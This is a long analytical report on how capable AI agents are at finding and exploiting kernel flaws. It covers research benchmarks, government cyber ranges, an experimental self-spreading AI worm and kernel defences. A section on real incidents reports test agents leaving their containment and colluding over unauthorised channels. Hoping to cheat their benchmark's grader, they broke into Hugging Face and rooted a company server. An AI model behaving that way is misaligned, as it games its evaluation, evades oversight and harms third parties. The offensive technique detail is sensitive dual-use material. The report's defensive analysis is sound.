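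With help from language models, the researchers found around 200 different crashes in Linux, and more than 20 of the bugs have CVE numbers so far. They describe one in detail, a race condition that more than four years of automatic testing and human review had missed. Fuzzers concentrate on inputs that reach new code, and this flaw produced no such signal until two operations collided at the right moment. An agent can recognise which functions belong together and direct the fuzzer towards them. After the crash, the agent worked out the cause in several hours, without human help but after many failed attempts.

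Exploiting the flaw was harder. The researchers gave the agent a collection of public and private techniques, but one of the kernel's protections stopped every attempt early, and after two days the agent still could not get around it. A human expert then studied the code and found a way past the protection using an unrelated part of the kernel. The agent had also been trying methods that could not work with this kernel's memory layout. It discovered this only from the errors, though an expert could have ruled them out in advance. After the researchers corrected it, the agent finished the exploit against Linux with its main protections on, and the exploit won $10,000 from kernelCTF.

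The agent seems to have done most of the work, with the expert supplying a few ideas it had failed to find. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that exploiting complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still requires human expertise at critical steps. They contrast this with a report from the security firm Calif, in which Claude wrote a remote exploit for the FreeBSD kernel. They argue that FreeBSD was easier because, by default, it lacks address randomisation and the check on return records. Carlini and colleagues describe the second protection slightly differently, but in both accounts the agent faced fewer protections than on Linux.

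One exploit is weak evidence for a general conclusion, and studying exploit writing was not the paper's purpose. The model also matters, because the Linux work used Claude Opus 4.6, which did poorly on ExploitGym's kernel cases even by the standards of May 2026.

The same paper has useful evidence about other kernels. In XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, the researchers' system found a memory error that any ordinary program could trigger. The error was in macOS from September 2023 until March 2026. Another XNU flaw, more than a decade old, can be triggered over a network, and to prove it the agent had to implement one side of a complex protocol. The system also found a flaw in a driver whose source code is private. Once, when the program that makes compiled code more readable was not running, the model used a simpler tool and still found problems. These results are more specific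 than Anthropic's claims about unnamed closed-source systems, although the researchers are withholding details of several flaws until the makers have fixed them.

The agents had more trouble with Windows drivers. Most of the flaws they suspected were not real, so the researchers added an automatic check for whether the suspected code can run the way the agent assumes. A person still had to sort through the suspected flaws that passed the check.

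### An intern's first kernel flaw

*When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) is by Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the Singapore security firm STAR Labs who had no experience of the Linux kernel before his internship. He practised on known flaws before he used AI to look for new ones. The AI helped him find a race condition in the kernel's network code, write a program that crashes the kernel and make the timing more reliable. He then had an exploit that turned an ordinary account into root on a desktop version of Linux.

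Lee was surprised by how good AI was at finding flaws, but he also reports lapses in its reasoning and clear blind spots. He says his own judgement was crucial, especially for the final adjustments. He wishes he had spent more time studying the kernel himself, because a person who understands it well can think of ideas that the AI overlooks.

The Hacker News (2026) points out that Lee did not disclose the model, his instructions or a record of the work, so it is hard to separate the AI's contribution from his. His exploit worked in all ten of his own test runs, but nobody has independently reproduced that result. He had entered it in the TyphoonPWN contest, which might have provided an outside test, but he drew eighth place in the queue and the organisers closed the category after three earlier entrants had won, before his exploit could run.

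Someone else had reported the same flaw two days before the contest. According to The Hacker News, it was Kyle Zeng, a researcher who uses the handle KyleBot and whom the official fix credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* instead calls KyleBot an AI system. Lee wasn't very surprised that someone had reported the flaw first, since AI had found it without much guidance.

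Such overlaps may be common. The security company VulnCheck counts at least five recent Linux flaws that give local users root access, many of them found with AI. It says that when one AI-assisted discovery gets a lot of attention, researchers tend to use it to direct their own models towards similar flaws. In at least one case, a published program that supposedly exploited a known flaw turned out to exploit a new one. Following guidance from an earlier discovery takes much less expertise than having the original idea.

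### Whether agents still need experts

Most of these researchers used models from spring 2026 or earlier. By autumn, agents had finished many exploits without an expert to help them at the difficult steps, both in *Aftershock* and in OpenAI's October run. The cases differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Bajaj and colleagues | *Aftershock* | OpenAI, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Cyber |
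| Target | Hardened Linux | Android, from an ordinary app | Ordinary Linux desktop |
| Reproduced flaws available | 1 described in detail | 38 | 1,724 |
| Flaws exploited | 1, with an expert's help | 17 | 948 |
| Spending | Not reported | $28,770 | $1,213,430 |

Newer models are probably a large part of why the agents in *Aftershock* succeeded where Bajaj and colleagues' agent failed. Lack of time probably wasn't what stopped the latter, since it spent two days on one obstacle, whereas most of the successful exploits in *Aftershock* took less than a day from start to finish. An easier target doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the Android phones in *Aftershock* had strong protections too.

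The choice of flaws also matters. Bajaj and colleagues wanted to exploit one particular, difficult flaw, while OpenAI's agents had more than a thousand to choose from and could concentrate on the most promising. An attacker who can be equally selective needs an expert's help much less.

*Aftershock* gives some direct evidence that experts still have an advantage on certain flaws. Its agent ran out of money before it could exploit three flaws that already had public exploits. Its failed attempts often stalled when parts of an exploit worked only with debugging tools, and an expert's suggestion might have helped there. But the agent also exploited flaws that had no known public exploit. So agents no longer always need an expert to break into a protected kernel, though they still do for some flaws.

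Agents have also taken over some of the decisions about which code to examine. Heelan selected the code for o3 himself, while OpenAI's agents chose their own targets within Linux, according to Help Net Security.

Researchers have found it harder to hand the checking of results over to agents. OpenAI's reviewers had to correct some of the agents' claims, and Manizada had to keep his grader outside the team. An independent test can replace some of this human work, but only if it resembles the real target. When Bajaj and colleagues used agents to examine about 25 web applications, the agents ran an attack program for every flaw they reported, but many reports were still wrong. Some of the attacks worked only because the test environment differed from the live one. A kernel exploit that works in a test can likewise fail on a machine with different settings, and a person who knows the target may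 notice the difference before the attack fails.

Lee's point about blind spots is harder to test, because even 948 discoveries don't include what the agents missed. The flaws that other people also reported don't help, since the agents had found all of those. A useful test would count how many of the flaws that people found in the same code without AI were missed by the agents. The result would matter most to defenders, who want to find every serious flaw, while an attacker can ignore the ones agents miss.

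## Tests of attacks that start outside the machine

Most of the kernel exploits described so far start from a program already running on the target, so an outside attacker must first get a program running there. Researchers study this stage with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent can attack safely. The attacker may be on the internet, outside the company's whole network, or may already control one office computer and be outside only the other machines on the network. Nearly all published range tests start from the second position, so they show how well agents move from one machine to the next but provide little evidence about how agents would get into the network.

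### The Last Ones

The best-known range is The Last Ones, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The range simulates a company network with four sections and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

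Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An earlier AISI report had GPT-5.5 finishing in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

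Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, luck alone would put the newer one at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. But the newer version is probably better, because it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

GPT-5.6 Sol later got the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters, were well behind. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

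The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and it doesn't penalize agents for setting off alerts. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. But the models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so they would probably have completed the attack more often with a higher limit.

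No step in the range is known to need a kernel flaw. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists six kinds of step: reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, movement between machines, reverse engineering and establishing further access. "Exploitation" could include a kernel flaw, but neither that paper nor AISI's posts mention one. A model that can't attack a kernel could apparently still finish the range.

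### A range with stronger protections

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate parts for office work, administration and research. The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. AISI planted flaws in The Last Ones for the agent to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that looks for suspicious activity on each machine (endpoint protection).

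Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, give these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

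GPT-5.6 Sol had led on The Last Ones only months earlier, so the change is large. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. Even 78% would be high for a network without a planted route.

Zero Energy was meant to include the initial break-in, but a set-up mistake removed most of that stage. The agents could reach internal systems without first compromising the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI describes their position as "assumed compromise". Mathur reports that the next version will test attacks starting outside the network and attacks starting inside it separately.

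No security team or defensive AI responded to the agents' actions either, though endpoint protection ran automatically. The models' safeguards were off, and the machines lacked the security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also switched off virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that protects some secrets even from an attacker who controls the kernel, because it worked badly in the simulation.

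Help Net Security reports that the agents' work drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating-system internals, but its article mentions no kernel exploit. Zero Energy is therefore much better evidence about attacks on networks than on kernels.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, says many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The simulated network is also small and has no real users or cloud services, so neither its size nor its layout is typical.

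### The adaptive worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so they stop spreading once administrators fix the flaws those exploits use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language-model agent could spread the same way while working out a new attack for each machine. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor, and kept the experiment inside an isolated virtual network.

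The network had 33 virtual machines: 20 Linux servers and workstations, five Linux machines designated as having graphics processors, four Windows machines and four simulated devices such as a camera and a printer. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm gained administrative control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the first percentage as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm correctly identified.

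These counts are fairly trustworthy because the researchers inspected each machine separately for signs of a break-in, rather than relying on the worm's logs, which it could alter.

The worm used no zero-days. It relied on problems that are common in company networks, such as outdated software, careless settings and passwords reused across machines. These gave it administrative control of most of the machines without any attack on the kernel. An attacker with the right password may not need a kernel exploit. In one run, which the researchers left out of the results, they had accidentally included a file with the network's administrative passwords, and the worm spread much faster.

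Kernel exploitation did play a part, though. On three Linux machines, the planned route was to log in with a reused password and then use a known kernel flaw to become root:

| Kernel flaw | Made public | Attempts that ended with root |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty Pipe | 2022 | 10 of 36 |
| Copy Fail | April 2026 | 13 of 23 |
| Dirty Frag (two flaws used together) | May 2026 | 15 of 17 |

Half of these 76 attempts succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if it ended with root, so a few may have succeeded by a route the researchers had not planned. A fourth machine ran an old version of Windows with EternalBlue, a remote flaw in a file-sharing driver that runs inside the kernel. The WannaCry worm used this flaw in 2017. The agent took over the machine in 8 of 30 attempts.

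A small, freely available model can find a machine, get into it and use a kernel flaw there without human help. This matters because ExploitGym and *Aftershock* both began with the agent's program already on the target. But the task took much less skill than writing a new kernel exploit. For Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, which became public after the model's training, the agent received a document with published instructions for exploiting them. Dirty Frag is also unusually reliable because it does not depend on winning a race condition.

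The conditions also strongly favoured the worm. It started from a machine the attacker already controlled, and every other machine had at least one vulnerability. No software or person tried to stop it. Every machine could reach every other, and Guan and colleagues say that even basic divisions within the network would have substantially limited the spread. They made no effort to hide the worm, and it left recognisable traces that a monitoring system could look for. A real attacker would probably try to hide those traces.

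Even so, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, which would give an alert defender plenty of time to respond. A real attack might take longer, because the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of processors instead of limiting the worm to those it captured.

The worm's copies also shared what they learned, which makes this one of the few tests in which cooperating agents attacked kernels. Guan and colleagues credit much of the worm's success to different copies retrying difficult machines, since only 44% of individual attempts succeeded. But copies can retry a machine without communicating, and the study didn't compare them with copies that shared nothing, so it can't show how much the cooperation added.

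### Entry and escalation under active defence

Separate studies have shown that agents can get into machines, as in the University of Illinois study, and take over kernels, as in *Aftershock*. A few demonstrations cover both steps. The worm did so using known flaws. Mythos Preview also reached a kernel from outside the machine in its FreeBSD attack and, with human help, in its browser attack.

No published test appears to join entry and kernel escalation while somebody is actively defending the target. The tests that come closest each leave something out:

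| Test | Where the attack starts | Defence during the attack | Kernel exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | None | None reported |
| Zero Energy | Inside the network, by mistake | Automatic endpoint protection | None reported |
| Adaptive worm | One compromised machine | None | Known flaws on a few machines |
| *Aftershock* | An app on the phone | The phone's built-in protections | Yes, with known flaws |

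In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on a network that The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes as defended. Only Claude Mythos completed the test, which ran from first access to full administrative control. Booz Allen scored the models using intrusion-detection sensors and security logs, which is a good check on the models' claims. But recording an attack doesn't stop it, and the article doesn't mention a team responding to the alerts or a kernel exploit.

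Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) claims that attackers' success fell from 100% to 0% when AI agents defended the targets. If that held elsewhere, results from undefended ranges would be a poor guide to attackers' success against well-defended networks. However, the source is a press release from a company that sells such agents, and it doesn't state how many attacks the company ran or whether any involved a kernel.

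Multiplying the success rate for entry (*f*) by the success rate for escalation (*e*) gives the success rate for the whole attack only if *e* is the chance of escalating on the machines that the agents broke into, from the accounts they obtained there. Separate tests of escalation do not measure that chance. An agent that breaks into a web server may end up in a container with access to very few system calls, whereas OpenAI's agents started from an ordinary desktop account.

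A single study can provide several values of *e*. In *Aftershock*, *e* could be 45%, the share of reproduced flaws that the agent exploited, or 90%, the median reliability of its finished exploits. The first figure applies to an attacker who still has to write the exploit, and the second to one who already has a finished exploit for the right version. Neither measures the chance that a particular phone still has the flaw.

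The two rates are also likely to depend on each other, because a neglected machine is easier to get into and more likely to have an old kernel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all machines are neglected:

| Machines | Entry | Kernel control after entry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected half | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Well-maintained half | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average of all machines | 11% | 50% | 9.1% |

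Multiplying the two averages gives 5.5%, but the true rate is 9.1%, because most of the machines that agents get into are neglected. Separate tests can therefore make the combined attack look harder than it is.

Active defence has the opposite effect. Breaking in may set off an alert, and the attacker can lose the foothold if a failed kernel exploit crashes the machine. If defenders cut off half of the successful entries before the exploit ran, the 9.1% would fall to about 4.6%. Nobody has measured how often defenders would manage this against current agents, so it is unknown whether simple multiplication gives a figure that is too high or too low.

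AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added endpoint protection but not the response. To test whether agents can break in from outside and then take over the kernel, a range would also need an attack that starts on the internet, up-to-date machines that can be taken over only through the kernel, and a count of the runs in which agents took over the kernel before defenders stopped them.

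## What has happened on real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exploited a kernel on one of the company's own servers, which nobody had told them to attack. A week earlier, agents in the same series of tests had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That attack was much larger and drew most of the attention, but according to OpenAI, the agents got in through exposed credentials and flaws in software other than the kernel.

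### The kernel exploit of 19 July

Both incidents arose from internal runs of ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents try to turn known crashes into exploits. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), agents left the environment meant to contain them. By 19 July, some were operating inside a container on a server in OpenAI's research network. They noticed that the server's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw, fetched an existing exploit and adapted it to the machine. The exploit gave them root access to the server itself, outside the container, and from there they moved to connected systems.

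The flaw, CVE-2026-53362, is a memory error in the kernel's networking code. Knox Systems' *Knox CVE Database* (2026) lists the flaw's publication date as 4 July, so the agents used it 15 days after it became public. An attacker must be able to create a private network environment to exploit the flaw. A security notice from the research-computing consortium OSG (2026) warns that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 lets ordinary users create one by default.

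OpenAI's timeline for the day, in UTC, includes these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on the server through the kernel flaw |
| 17:34 | Agents solve an exercise that the benchmark had set |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the runs |

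The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool. The agents read them 76 minutes before gaining root, so the kernel exploit can't have exposed them. OpenAI appears to attribute that access to a separate run on the same day, in which agents reused material that earlier agents had left behind. The kernel flaw clearly added control of one server and a way to reach others. Stronger isolation between the systems would have limited that.

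OpenAI had a security team, which the simulated networks did not. The first alert came almost four hours before the kernel exploit, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 98 minutes after the agents had root access. They later rebuilt the compromised group of servers, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven the Hugging Face attack. The company reports no effect on customer data.

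On 27 August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* reports that CISA recommended installing the fix by 30 August. Federal agencies had until 10 September to fix another flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited, in different software.

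The listing is probably based on OpenAI's own incident, since SecurityWeek found no other reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone else had used the flaw by then, even though a listing normally means that attackers are using a flaw against real targets, and OSG read this one that way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best account of how the agents worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. It concentrates on 7 to 13 July, so it covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the kernel exploit.

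OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with each other and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Some ExploitGym cases are probably impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898. These 198 cases make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the cases the agents discussed with each other. Greenblatt writes in a separate summary that within four hours the agents had a general method of cheating. They didn't trust it, because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about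 that program. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the cheat would have worked.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained root on at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in a single container to having administrative access across several groups of servers.

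In this attack, agents got into a company from outside and gained root by taking over a program that already had high privileges on the machine, without using a kernel exploit. In the attack of 19 July they used a kernel exploit but started inside the company's network, so neither attack combined entry from outside with kernel exploitation.

Hugging Face's defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

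### How the agents shared the work

The agents soon took on different roles, though nobody had assigned them. One agent started the main message board and later handed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. The agents also developed rules for holding or vetoing actions on shared systems, although these rules sometimes broke down and the agents came into conflict.

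Discoveries spread quickly among the agents. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them. The next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, a second agent reproduced it, and hundreds switched to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active joined in, though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

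Some agents with little budget left also risked their own chance of passing to try something whose result would help the others. Wijk and colleagues argue that a lone agent could not have run some of these experiments, and that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached.

This is the best evidence from a real system that cooperation adds something, but the study had no lone agent with the same total computing for comparison. Self-sacrifice was also valuable partly because the test gave each agent one target that it could not replace. An attacker could give a lone agent a fresh copy of the target after every failed experiment. In the period studied, the group never achieved its main aim of finding a general way to get cheated answers past the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much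 of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. Most of the reading was done by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and, Wijk and colleagues warn, may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the stories about particular agents.

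There is much less evidence about whether agents cooperated on the kernel exploit. OpenAI says "agents" found the flaw, fetched the exploit and adapted it, but doesn't say which agent did what. A single agent could plausibly have done all of this, since the worm's much smaller model often did the same with published instructions. Cooperation may have mattered more for reaching the server than for taking over its kernel.

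### How unusual the conditions were

The agents cooperated without being told to, but OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. The company believes the model carried this habit over to situations where the tool was switched off. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply over the run.

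OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do at their best. In preliminary tests after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary users get. This is reassuring about accidents but less so about deliberate attacks, because the result concerns what models do when nobody has asked them to break in, whereas a criminal would be asking them to.

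Few attackers could assemble tens of thousands of leading agents and let some of them run for days inside a target's network, but the kernel step itself didn't require such rare resources. The agents started from someone else's exploit for a known kernel flaw. This doesn't prove that they couldn't have found a new one, because they found previously unknown flaws in other software during the same tests. The known flaw may only have been the quickest route. Either way, a server with a flaw that had been public for 15 days was vulnerable to them.

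OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation. Similar but smaller accidents have happened elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### What criminals and states have done with agents

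In the July incidents, the people in charge did not want an attack. There is less evidence about people who do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code agent for espionage against about thirty organisations. The agent did most of the practical work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the group relied mainly on widely available penetration-testing tools. The same month, Google's threat analysts reported that a Russian state group had used malware against Ukraine that got commands from a language model while it ran but was otherwise conventional.

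A 2026 study by Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, looked more closely at ordinary criminals, drawing on logs and instruction files that attackers had left behind when they used AI tools. One attacker, who seemed to understand little about programming, used a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic. This attacker apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another had a model build and run a bulk-mail system for testing tens of millions of addresses.

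The third operation was closer to the threat considered here. Its operator, probably a French speaker, used AI to build a system that broke into web servers through a published flaw and collected passwords and other secrets. In standing instructions, the operator told the assistant to launch three to five or more research agents in parallel before writing code for any new service. Talos rates this person as a novice-to-intermediate programmer and found no sign of original vulnerability research, but a known flaw was enough, as it was on OpenAI's server.

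No criminal or state is confirmed to have used agents against a kernel flaw in any of these cases. But Talos also describes more capable attackers who have assembled pipelines of zero-days to disclose or sell. Such a pipeline could also be used against a kernel.

Attackers do exploit kernels. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities contains more than two dozen Linux kernel flaws, according to SecurityWeek. CyberMaterial's *CISA adds major Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CISA added a logic error in the kernel's cryptographic code and gave federal agencies until 15 May to fix it. A listing shows that somebody exploited the flaw, but it doesn't identify the attacker and wouldn't normally show whether an agent helped.

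### Why missing reports are weak evidence

The July incidents suggest how hard such a case would be to recognise. OpenAI had its agents' records, often including their reasoning, but did not connect its tests with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. The two companies made the connection partly by comparing stolen credentials, which is possible only when the source of an attack cooperates. The public learned of the kernel exploit more than five weeks after it happened.

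An ordinary victim has none of those records. A kernel exploit also comes late in an attack, so investigators may find how the attacker got in but miss what happened next, especially if the attacker used root access to delete logs. Even if they recover the exploit, they may not be able to tell whether an agent wrote it.

AI companies can see what customers do with their models, but not what people do with open-weight models on private computers. Talos could study the attackers in its sample only because they had left files behind, so the sample probably overrepresents careless people. The attackers best able to use agents against a kernel are likely to be more careful.

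The absence of public reports may be only weak evidence that criminals and states have not used agents against a kernel. Let *q* be the probability, before looking for reports, that criminals or states have done so, and let *r* be the probability that a public report would exist if they had. If there is no report, and false reports never occur, the first probability falls to *q*(1−*r*)/(1−*qr*). Suppose *q* is 50%. The probability then falls to about 9% if *r* is 90%, but only to about 44% if *r* is 20%. These values are invented, but everything known about the July incidents suggests that *r* is low.

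A lack of reports may also mean that attackers seldom need to exploit the kernel. OpenAI's agents gained root at Hugging Face without a kernel exploit, and the worm rarely used one. Kernel exploits risk crashing the machine, so attackers have little reason to use one when another method works.

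## Defences inside and around the kernel

A defence can remove kernel flaws, make them harder to exploit, or limit what an attacker gains by taking over the kernel. Agents that can make many low-effort attempts at once most weaken the defences that only make flaws harder to exploit.

As an invented example, suppose an attempt to write an exploit costs $100 and works half the time. A working exploit then costs $200 on average. A mitigation that lowers the success rate to 5% raises the average to $2,000. When each attempt took a specialist several weeks, a tenfold increase could make an attack impractical, but an attacker with agents can run twenty attempts overnight. If developers have removed the flaw, or administrators have blocked access to the code that contains it, the success rate is zero however many agents try.

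### Closing parts of the kernel that users don't need

Copy Fail, one of the flaws the adaptive worm used, is in code that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's cryptography. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, says it gives any logged-in user root access on almost every Linux distribution since 2017. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* reports that the exploit came from using a language model to examine the kernel for about an hour.

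Most programs have their own cryptographic code and never use this feature. Administrators could therefore stop the attack without waiting for a fix, by disabling one kernel module and filtering the system calls that lead to it. Bugcrowd advised organisations that had already blocked the feature to install the fix on their normal schedule, and others to act within a day.

The kernel exploit on OpenAI's own server in July needed a private network environment, so a similar restriction could have stopped it. In *Aftershock*, missing permissions accounted for over 60% of the flaws that the agent failed to reproduce, and switched-off features for about 20%. These figures are the clearest measurement so far of a defence stopping an AI agent. A larger budget would not have helped the agent with those flaws.

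The main drawback of disabling kernel features is that some programs may stop working. Some browsers and container tools, for example, use user namespaces to build their own sandboxes, so an administrator who bans them for ordinary users may weaken one protection while adding another. Disabling features is easier on a server with one job than on a desktop, where nobody knows in advance which programs the owner will install.

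Administrators also can't close off the whole kernel, because every program needs some system calls. OpenAI's agents found 948 exploitable flaws in about 2.8 million lines of code. If the flaws were spread evenly, closing off half of that code would still leave about 474 of them. Reducing the attack surface works very well against flaws in the closed code, but a general-purpose machine will usually still have many in the code that stays open.

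### How well mitigations hold up

Mitigations are meant for flaws that attackers can still reach. In *SoK: Take a Deep Step into Linux Kernel Hardening Effectiveness*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared 51 kernel defences with 121 public exploits from 2015 onwards. They broke the exploits down into 64 recurring steps and found 23 that none of the defences covers. They rated 31 of the defences as obsolete or possible to bypass, and the other 20 as relatively secure.

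The defences vary greatly in how many exploits they stop. Only 4 of 70 relevant exploits could get past control-flow checks, which restrict where the kernel's code may jump. All 33 relevant exploits could get past address randomisation at one common step that it should hinder. People rarely publish exploits that failed, so these counts probably understate how many attacks the defences stop.

Attackers can also get around a strong defence. Enter.co reports that five of the ten unfamiliar techniques that OpenAI's agents used were "data-only", meaning they alter the kernel's data without changing the order in which its code runs. Control-flow checks cannot detect such attacks.

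Mitigations that depend on a secret are especially vulnerable when an attacker can easily make many guesses. One Linux feature moves the kernel's working memory by a random amount at each system call, but Hu and colleagues note that this gives only five bits of randomness, or 32 possible positions. A single guess is right about 3% of the time, and at least one of 100 independent guesses is right about 96% of the time (1−(31/32)^100).

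Another setting determines whether an attacker gets 100 guesses. Linux can keep running after some kernel errors, which allows further guesses, or stop the machine at the first such error. Stopping preserves much of the secret's value, but it also means an ordinary bug can bring the machine down.

Many machines don't use the defences that already exist. Hu and colleagues examined ten popular Linux distributions in June 2025 and found that the distributions switched on between 17 and 38 of these defences by default. Debian had 27, Ubuntu 28 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 33. One version of MX Linux even left out address randomisation. Some defences slow the machine down, so turning them all on isn't always sensible. Linux 6.7 introduced a recommended configuration that distributions can use as a starting point for balancing protection and speed.

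Hu and colleagues considered only flaws that corrupt memory, which make up about 70% of kernel CVEs. Most mitigations do nothing against a logic error such as CIFSwitch.

The evidence on how well these defences work against AI agents is mixed. Two thirds of the kernel exploits in ExploitGym failed after Wang and colleagues switched on two defences, and one protection delayed Bajaj and colleagues' agent for two days. However, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview bypassed address randomisation in Linux by itself.

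### OpenAI's run on a hardened kernel

OpenAI also ran its pipeline against an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF. The target had a hardened kernel with a reduced attack surface, so the run tested both defences together. Help Net Security gives figures for this run and for the larger one on a standard distribution:

| | Standard distribution | Hardened kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Root exploits | 948 | 21 |
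| Programs that leak kernel information | 291 | 25 |
| Cost | $1,213,430 | $32,936 |
| Average cost per root exploit | $1,280 | $1,568 |

The hardened run took 112 hours. An exploit cost only about 23% more than on the standard distribution, but this doesn't show that hardening has little value, because the comparison ignores how much OpenAI spent on each target and how many flaws each target contained.

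The budget for the standard distribution was about 37 times larger, and each further flaw tends to cost more to find after the easy ones are found. The two average costs therefore come from very different stages of a search, and neither is the cost of the next exploit.

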